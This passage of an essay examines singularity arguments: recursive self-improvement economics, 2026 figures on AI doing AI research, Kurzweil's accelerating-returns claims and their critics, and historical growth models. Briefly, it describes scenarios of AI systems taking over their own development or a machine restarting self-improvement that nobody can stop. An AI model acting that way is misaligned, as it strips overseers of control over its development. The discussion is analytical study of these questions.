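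Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years. But with a tenth of the spending, his own equation makes the community only ten times its original size after nearly ten years, and it doesn't pass a hundred times until about six weeks before the infinity point. His estimate therefore depends on the part of the curve closest to that point, where he thought the equations were least reliable.

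The second equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing improves, however much they have already discovered. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. If Solomonoff's equation had been right, 18 times as many researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

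The 18-fold increase was spread over about 21 doublings in that period, so each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the one before. In the growth equation, this corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8, so growth slows.

In Good's argument, the researchers are machines that get cleverer as chips improve, unlike the people in Bloom's data. Critics of the intelligence explosion often leave out this difference. If each doubling of chip density also raised research productivity by more than 14%, the gain would outweigh the growing difficulty of research and progress would accelerate. Bloom's result shows how large the gain must be, but not whether machines can achieve it. The required gain is fairly small for chips, although a machine that made researchers much more productive would still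 have to wait for factories and experiments.

### AI research by AI in 2026

Early attempts to make programs improve themselves failed. Solomonoff mentions that Newell and Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Lenat's program Eurisko invented useful rules of thumb in several fields but failed to find good ones for itself. By 2026, AI companies were relying on their models for much of their programming and publishing figures about it.

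| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% | Anthropic's own count |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | up about 8 times | Anthropic's own count |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models to make the ratings |
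| Productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times | Self-reports that Anthropic published |
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reports in a METR survey |

Press accounts of Anthropic's June report differ on the first figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives 80%, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives over 90%. The 26% comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, where "leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision.

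Almost everything in the table is self-reported, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then and no longer slow programmers down, but the result is still a reason to distrust the size of self-reported gains. Lines of code are a poor measure too, since a model can easily write more of them than a job needs.

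Even accurate figures would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because speeding up one part of a process doesn't shorten the other parts (Amdahl's law). Suppose writing code takes half of a 100-day project and AI makes it eight times faster. The project would then take about 56 days, and it would still take 50 if coding were instant. The Next Web reported that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. If the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research as a whole would go about 35% faster. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling in the overall pace of progress.

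OpenAI said in a post on 6 September 2026, *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. This sounds like a useful assistant, but it is far from Good's machine, which would need no human help.

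Independent evidence is scarce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to tell how often this happens, but they fit a common view that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging which research is worth doing or whether it worked.

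*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the whole feedback loop. Most of the group are university economists, and the lead author works at METR. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips, as it would if *r* were above 1. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from full automation, because AI could do all the research and still not accelerate it if ideas became hard enough to find.

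In their loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. They estimate its strength roughly like this:

- Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to reach a given level of ability, has tripled each year. Research effort has also grown about threefold a year. So each time efficiency doubles, effort has to double as well to keep up the same percentage pace.
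- Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index.
- To keep the loop going unaided, those 4.5 points must therefore double research productivity, which takes about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on what engineers report about AI tools. Over 4.5 points, this makes research only about one and a half times as productive. On these numbers the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself, and progress would slow if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing. They call the calculation rough and add that the gain per point has been rising, so it could cross the threshold before long.

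The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. The paper takes the tripling of efficiency from one published estimate but lists several others, and using those in the same formula changes the result.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a 9% gain is already more than enough. But the estimates don't all measure the same thing. For example, the tenfold figure covers every stage of training, while the threefold figure covers only pre-training. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort may now be growing faster than threefold. If so, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher. It is a reasonable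 best guess that self-improvement has not taken off, but nobody outside the companies could be confident of it.

Computing power for experiments may be the most important bottleneck, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. A company that replaced a thousand researchers with a million AI ones but had the same number of chips might mainly end up with more ideas waiting to be tested. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help. Economists have tried to estimate how far research labour can substitute for computing, but their results so far are inconclusive.

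A loop of self-improvement could also sustain itself for a while and then stop. AI will probably help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and some of these can only go so far. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimizing it can at most double its speed. Progress would come in spurts that end when AI can't help with the remaining problems. Machines might also get better at improving algorithms but not at work where success is slow or expensive to judge.

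In its June report, Anthropic described three possible paths for AI. In the first, the current trend stalls because progress follows an S-curve or because energy and chips run short. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought this unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. That is a weak reason, since progress on an S-curve might not have visibly flattened yet either. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path, where efficiency keeps rising but people stay in control of the direction. In the third, AI systems take over their own development completely.

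Chalmers thought in 2010 that the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivation, rather than any of these technical problems. People might decide not to build the next machine, or the machines might not want to build their own successors. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, which showed that companies will sometimes hold back, at least for a few weeks. Chalmers doubted that such restraint could last indefinitely, because a single machine that valued creating better machines might restart the process if nobody else could stop it.

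## The argument from accelerating technology

Kurzweil, an inventor known for reading machines for blind people and for speech-recognition software, bases his case for a singularity on trends that began long before AI. If he is right, people can predict its date by extending those trends.

### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution speeds itself up, both in living things and in technology. Each stage produces better tools for the next. For example, engineers use computers to design faster computers. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it.

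He turned this into a small model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, the knowledge of how to build computers, and computers help people add to that knowledge. If spending on computing is *N*, then

d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *N* × *W*

With constant spending, *W* grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the percentage growth rate of *W*, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The solution he printed simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly, but his equations do lead to the result he claims.)

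His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only the last part of the chart because it describes integrated circuits, and earlier machines used electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

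Kurzweil accepts that each of these technologies follows a logistic curve and levels off. He argues that the pressure to find a replacement then grows, and a new technology takes over and continues the exponential growth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, followed by three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

He also claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to have counted ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is under 15,000. The difference hardly matters, because there is no unit for measuring progress.

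In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil added charts in which the gaps between major events in the history of life and technology shrink from billions of years to decades. He expects AI to be able to do "everything that any human being can do" by 2029, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He dates the singularity to 2045, when he thinks people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept the law and both dates.

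An exponential curve has no special point that could mark a singularity. The past looks flat and the future looks steep from any date, so Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, titled his criticism "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, not a point of infinity. Density there is finite but high enough to make it hard for anyone outside to see further. This answers the objection about infinity, but it makes the singularity's date depend on how much change one thinks is too much to follow.

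### Where the curve levels off

Kurzweil's most persistent critic is Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that growth that looks exponential is the early part of a logistic curve.

The gap between the two curves grows slowly at first. If *p* is the share of the ceiling that the logistic has reached, the exponential it started out as is higher by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). With a ceiling of 1,000, the comparison looks like this:

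| Share of ceiling | Logistic | Exponential | Gap | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.1 | 1% | 100-fold |
| 10% | 100 | 111 | 11% | 10-fold |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 100% | 2-fold |

Nobody could find a gap of 1% in data on computer prices, because one machine can cost several times as much as another from the same year. Even a gap of 11% would be hard to see, particularly because a forecaster who doesn't know the true exponential will fit one through the middle of the data. The gap becomes obvious only when little growth remains.

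Kurzweil reported high correlation coefficients for his exponential fits. Modis (2006) pointed out in *The Singularity Myth* that these are weak support, since a line can correlate perfectly with data and still have a completely wrong slope. He found that a logistic curve fitted American economic output about three times better than Kurzweil's exponential.

Kurzweil and Modis agree that growth has a limit. Kurzweil thinks computing won't approach its physical limits in this century, while Modis thinks a chain of logistic curves is itself part of a larger one, which also levels off. They therefore disagree about how high the limit is, and Modis has no reliable way to estimate it. When he fitted a logistic curve to world population since 1900, he got a limit of about 9 billion, but fitting one to the last 2,000 years gave 1,750 billion, with a margin of error of up to 75%.

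Some of his fits have worked well. Using data up to 1988, he forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, and the share did stop rising in the mid-1990s. But he judged that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and it later passed 90%. In 2012 he predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double at most three more times. Intel's new Poulson processor had 3.1 billion, so his limit was about 25 billion. Nvidia's 2022 AI chip has 80 billion. It is a different kind of chip and about 50% larger, but this explains only part of the difference.

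*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Modis criticises Kurzweil but shares his approach of forecasting from long-run curves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead doubts that any such curve is a law. In his review *The Singularity Is Far*, he sees technological progress as a series of fragile victories that people could easily have lost.

Kurzweil may also have chosen technologies that happened to improve exponentially. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. But the researcher Béla Nagy has collected cost and performance figures for many technologies, and *Technological forecasting* describes his database as perhaps the most systematic attempt of this kind. He found roughly exponential trends in many of them, though most improve far more slowly than computing.

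### Counting milestones

The charts of historical milestones are weaker evidence than the computing data, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Most of Kurzweil's milestones came from Modis, who had gathered lists of turning points in the history of the universe and grouped 302 events into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil presented the lists as 15 independent sources. According to Modis, one of the 15 was an average of 13 others, another consisted of his own guesses, and part of the data came from a biology professor's homework assignment.

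Lists like these can show acceleration even if none took place. Suppose one major event has happened every year throughout history, but people forget most of the old ones, so that the chance of an event appearing on a list today is one divided by its age in years. The list will then include an average of 2.3 events from each of the periods 1,000 to 10,000, 100 to 1,000, and 10 to 100 years ago. The average gap between listed events falls from about 4,000 years in the first period to 400 in the second and 40 in the third, so history seems to have sped up a hundredfold even though the true rate never changed.

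Modis's list has a similar pattern. The gap from each milestone to the next is often around half the milestone's age, whether it happened 100 years ago or five million. His older milestones also combine more events. One includes the first complex cells, the origin of sex and the arrival of oxygen in the atmosphere, which would be three milestones if a compiler separated them as finely as modern inventions. Using many lists, as Kurzweil did, reduces the effect of one person's taste but can't remove a bias that all the compilers share.

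Modis raised this possibility himself, as devil's advocate, after someone told him he should have included Facebook. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. Fading memory can't account for all the acceleration, since farming and industry certainly changed how fast people could produce things. But it does make the chart's smooth curve untrustworthy.

The milestones don't show which curve is right either. Modis assumed that all 28 were equally important, and measured the change each one brought by how soon the next one followed. An exponential and a logistic curve fitted the result about equally well. Andrey Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits a hyperbola to the same kind of data. The hyperbola reaches infinity around 2029, which he interprets as the point where change will begin to slow.

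The exponential and logistic fits produced different forecasts. The exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The logistic fit predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reported that none of the five milestones predicted for 2009 to 2021 had appeared, and that his logistic forecast still stood.

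A year later, Modis (2025) changed the list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He counts AI as a milestone about as important as the internet and expects the next one around 2050. If AI's date is the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came 13 years later than the exponential forecast and 11 years earlier than the logistic one. The last three gaps on his earlier list were 123, 50 and 45 years, and the gap before AI would be 27, so by his measure change is still accelerating. Modis (2026) nevertheless argues that change may soon begin to slow. One more event can hardly decide the question, especially when Modis both chose the event and tested the forecast against it.

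### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a brain research institute, objected to Kurzweil's timetable on different grounds. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving. They argued that software would not keep up, because it depends on scientific understanding, which doesn't advance on a regular schedule.

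According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level software could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves thought this was happening in brain science, where they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They argued that copying a brain wouldn't avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their example that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate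 its flight, because you also have to know how the parts work together.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. His main answer was that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen suggested, because the instructions for growing it have to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, smaller than many computer programs. The brain has far more connections than the genome could specify one by one, so it must repeat the same patterns many times and fill in the details by learning.

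This is a good argument that a fairly short program could learn to be intelligent, but a poor argument that researchers will soon understand the brain. The genome works only inside a living cell, and even a short set of instructions can have effects that nobody can predict by reading them.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied more simply that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. So far this has not produced human-level AI. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram also does not by itself show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes, which was Allen's point about the bird.

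Developers succeeded by the third route instead. They took only the general idea of a neural network from brain science and built large language models without the detailed understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves had thought necessary. Kurzweil was also wrong about the route, since in 2001 he considered reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software.

The complexity brake may still be real in brain science. AI Impacts criticised Allen for giving no measure of progress in either field, which left no way to tell whether progress was too slow to meet a particular date. AI researchers improved their systems' abilities much faster than their own understanding of how the systems worked. Allen could still be right about 2045 if the remaining abilities require that understanding.

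### Objections in IEEE Spectrum

Three years before Allen's article, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main engineers' association, published a special report on the singularity. In it, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, citing domed cities and nuclear-powered cars. He also warned that processing power is not "pixie dust". He was right that hardware alone would not be enough, but large neural networks turned out to gain more from extra computing power than most earlier methods had.

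Gordon Moore, for whom the law is named, also doubted that a singularity would happen, according to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010). He argued that people are more than their intellects, and could not see how machines would match the complexity of a whole human being, including the use of hands. Robots still handle unfamiliar objects much worse than people do. But almost no intellectual work would require a machine to have hands, so Moore's objection applies better to Kurzweil's claim that AI will do everything a person can.

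Kurzweil's account of people merging with machines depends on tiny robots. In 2001 he expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030. The physicist Richard Jones argued that ordinary engineering fails at that scale, where water behaves like thick syrup, surfaces stick together and moving molecules constantly batter any device. Living cells cope with these conditions by using soft, flexible machinery, unlike the rigid devices that enthusiasts had drawn. Nothing close to Kurzweil's robots exists in 2026. This is a serious problem for his account of 2045, though not for AI that stays in data centres.

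The report also questioned forecasts based on a few early measurements. Between 2002 and 2006, the speed at which people could send signals from their brains to a computer rose from 2 bits a minute to 40, and enthusiasts concluded that it would match speech by 2020. In 2023 two Californian teams used brain implants to turn paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was too early, and getting this close required surgery, but it was more accurate than one might expect from extrapolating two measurements.

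### The price of computing since 2001

Kurzweil published a formula for his computing curve, so we can check it against later machines. In a 2007 study of computing since the nineteenth century, the economist William Nordhaus had already found a major break around the Second World War, which looks more like a jump to a faster exponential than like the steady acceleration in Kurzweil's curve.

The years after 2001 fit the formula badly. Kurzweil had counted on smaller transistors to run faster and to let chipmakers fit more of them on a chip, which together quadrupled computing power every two years. Smaller transistors had also needed less voltage, so a chip could run faster without getting hotter. By the mid-2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because the transistors leaked too much current. The resulting heat problem held back clock speeds, and chipmakers responded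 by putting several processors on each chip.

In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips, the kind most AI developers use, released between 2006 and 2021. They found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years.

| | Kurzweil's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 2006–2021 | about 1 year | 2.5 years |
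| Total growth, 2006–2021 | about 26,000-fold | 64-fold |
| A supercomputer reaches 20 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate for a brain | 2010 | 2013 |
| The same power for $1,000 | 2023 | a 2022 graphics card offered about 1/400 of it |

The last row is slightly unfair to Kurzweil, because he assumed that the simpler arithmetic of neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary arithmetic. The same card can do about 660 trillion of these simpler operations a second, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 50. Moravec's hardware forecast did better mainly because his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's.

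When processor speeds levelled off, a new approach took over, as Kurzweil's law requires. Graphics chips do thousands of calculations at once, so they kept improving when single processors could not. But growth continued more slowly than before, whereas Kurzweil expected each new technology to speed it up. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon, and manufacturers have used three-dimensional designs mostly in memory chips.

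Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that information technology would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives a factor of only 34 million, so his forecast required the doubling time to keep shrinking. The doubling time has lengthened instead, which is strong evidence against double exponential improvement in the price of computing, although ordinary exponential improvement has continued.

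AI developers made up for this by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At the rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found, cheaper chips would account for growth of only about a third a year. The rest came mostly from using more chips, running them for longer and designing them for neural networks. Kurzweil included rising spending in his model, but he expected it to make computing cheaper at an ever faster rate.

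### How his forecasts have scored

In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, most of them from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 127 of the 147, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct.

Independent graders gave lower scores. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI forecasts with Kaj Sotala, reported that volunteers had judged roughly half of the predictions for 2009 true or partly true. Armstrong thought this a respectable result for detailed forecasts made ten years ahead. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 from the same book. The volunteers judged more than half simply false and only about a quarter true or partly true. They came largely from online forums for people interested in AI, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain the low scores.

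Some of the failures came from assuming that people would adopt a technology once engineers could build it. Kurzweil, in *Accelerating Intelligence*, predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and glasses would project images directly onto people's retinas. Companies now sell glasses with displays, but most people still look at screens. Kurzweil had allowed for acceleration and was still too early, so the fall in scores between 2009 and 2019 also counts against the idea that acceleration makes the more distant future arrive sooner than people expect.

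Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 doesn't depend on those results, and it has a formal test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Three judges will each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours each, and try to identify the computer. The money will go to the winner's chosen charity.

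## Farming, industry and the next rise in the rate of growth

A computer could pass the Turing test in Kurzweil's bet and still change society much less than farming or industry did. The argument that advanced AI would bring a change on that scale rests partly on economic history, because the growth of the whole economy sped up with farming and again with industry.

### What counts as a discontinuity

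According to Thorstad, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Writers use "discontinuity" for at least three kinds of change:

- One technology jumps far above its earlier trend.
- The growth rate of the whole economy rises and stays higher.
- Most people start to live differently, for example in the work they do or in how many of their children survive.

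A large enough rise in the rate of economic growth or change in way of life can be a societal discontinuity. A jump in one technology may cause a societal discontinuity but is not one itself.

A one-time jump in output and a lasting rise in the growth rate have very different long-run effects. Suppose an economy growing 2% a year gains an extra 20% of output all at once, then returns to 2% growth. A century later, it is still 20% ahead of its old path. If its growth rate had risen to 3% instead, it would be 165% ahead.

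In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends. For each of 38 trends, its researchers measured jumps by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events each represented more than a hundred years of progress, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. The researchers had looked for trends in which people suspected a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer than these numbers suggest.

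Even a very large jump can have little effect on society. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was so big that nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, but it lost money as a passenger liner. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. None of the ten events visibly raised the growth rate of the world economy.

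### The Industrial Revolution as a test case

The Industrial Revolution is almost the reverse case, because it transformed society without a sudden jump. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but in 1800 British industry still got far more of its power from water wheels than from steam.

British incomes rose slowly too. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that showed a clear take-off by the early nineteenth century, but in 1985 Nicholas Crafts published much lower estimates.

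| Period | Yearly growth in British income per head, Deane and Cole | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 1830–1870 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Average income doubled between 1760 and 1830 on Deane and Cole's figures, but rose by only about a quarter on Crafts's. The estimates differ largely because they give different weights to the few industries that changed quickly, such as cotton. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and grows 6% a year adds only 0.3 percentage points to the economy's annual growth. Most economic historians now accept that the take-off was gradual, though they still argue about the numbers.

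England's population also roughly doubled in those seventy years. In earlier centuries, such growth had tended to lower living standards, so even a small rise in income per head was a break with the past. In 1798 Thomas Malthus published his theory that population growth keeps most people poor. The theory described the previous few thousand years fairly well, but it was then ceasing to apply to Britain.

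The Industrial Revolution therefore counts as a societal discontinuity on both tests, but only over a long enough period. Growth in income per head rose roughly tenfold and stayed high, and by 1851 more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. But the change took about a century, and someone in 1800 with perfect statistics would have seen little sign of it in the growth rate. So neither weak growth in the first decades of a new technology nor rapid growth in one industry is good evidence of whether the technology will ever transform the economy.

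Farming took even longer. One estimate is that output doubled about every 900 years. At that rate, the economy would have grown by about 2% in a thirty-year generation, too little for anyone to notice. People's way of life changed much more visibly, because farmers settled in villages and worked the same land every year.

### Hanson's growth modes

That estimate comes from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The May 2000 revision treats economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly constant interval. Hanson used the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output, most of which De Long derived from population, and added newer population estimates for prehistory. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

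| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 12% | 2020 |

Hanson combined an old mode with output *x* and a new one with output *y* using the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. If *a* is large, total output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches quickly. If *a* is close to zero, the two modes blend for a long time. The best fit for farming was 2.4, a sharp switch, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for land. For industry it was 0.094, a very gradual switch. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better tools.

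Hanson then asked how fast a further mode would grow if it resembled the earlier ones. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. As a third precedent, he used the hunting economy, which grew about 152 times as fast as the largest animal brains had before people appeared, when they doubled in size every 34 million years. Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 9, 16 and 15 days.

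In one of Hanson's illustrations, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the world economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He expected physical limits to stop such growth within a few decades.

The estimate is less precise than the similarity of the three ratios makes it look. One ratio compares an economy with the size of animals' brains. Another depends on the hunting growth rate, for which Hanson had only two population estimates before 10,000 BC. The result also depends on the formula. When Hanson instead added four exponentials together, the fit was almost as good, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but the same reasoning gave a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

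His dates were even less certain. If the next mode began once industry had increased output as much as farming or hunting had, it would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson also tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial mode's takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020.

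Hanson released a substantially revised version in October 2000. Holden Karnofsky, who later helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes its conclusion in *A note on historical economic growth*. In May, Hanson had written that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the revised conclusion, he wrote that it "could see" such a change, with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". He also wrote in the revised abstract that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. He had become more cautious about whether the change would happen, but the growth he described was slightly faster.

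People can now check the 2020 date, but only indirectly, because nobody measures each mode's share of the economy. When two modes are equal in Hanson's formula, the growth rate is halfway between their separate rates. World output should have been growing by about 5.7% a year in 2020, after growing about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It only doubled over that period, growing by about 3.7% a year. The pandemic shrank output in 2020, and growth afterwards settled at a little over 3%.

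The industrial mode did not become dominant in 2020 in the way the model required. In the model, world growth rises throughout, but actual growth has been slower since 2000 than in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was close to 5%. This doesn't rule out a new mode, because a faster sector could still be too small to show up in the total. Hanson's example is scientific journals, whose number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. But the slower growth does count against the 6.3-year doubling time, which is the starting point for all the forecasts of doubling times in days and weeks.

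### The population curve that ended in 2026

The main rival to Hanson's account is that growth has been speeding up continuously, with the farming and industrial revolutions as bumps on a single hyperbolic curve.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could form a more effective coalition against nature, so it would grow faster. Their best fit for population in year *t* was

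*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The formula predicts an infinite population in mid-November 2026 (2026.87), plus or minus 5.5 years. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose Friday 13 November, his birthday. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not literally expect an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to population control.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
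|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

For three decades the real population was slightly above the curve. In 1987 Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The population fell below the curve in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, which also reports that the growth rate had peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The formula implied only 1.5% that year. The growth rate had therefore been falling for thirty years before the formula's failure was visible in the total population.

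The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The economic demographer Dean Spears points out that the population boom came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children, and death rates can fall only so far. Once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Education, paid work and contraception gave women more control over family size, and fewer families needed children to work on farms.

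The curve would have failed soon even if parents had not changed their behaviour. Few countries have ever grown by more than 4% a year through births alone, and the growth rate implied by the formula passed 4% in 2002 and reached 14% by 2020. In 1960 Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that avoiding doomsday would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, which they thought extraordinarily difficult. The world birth rate is now less than half what it was then, and the United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

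The formula fitted two thousand years of data with an average error of about 7% and correctly described the next thirty years. The researchers thought that more people caused faster population growth, but that link broke when families could afford more children and chose not to have them. The researchers could not have predicted this from their data, because nothing like it had happened on a world scale before.

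### From population to output

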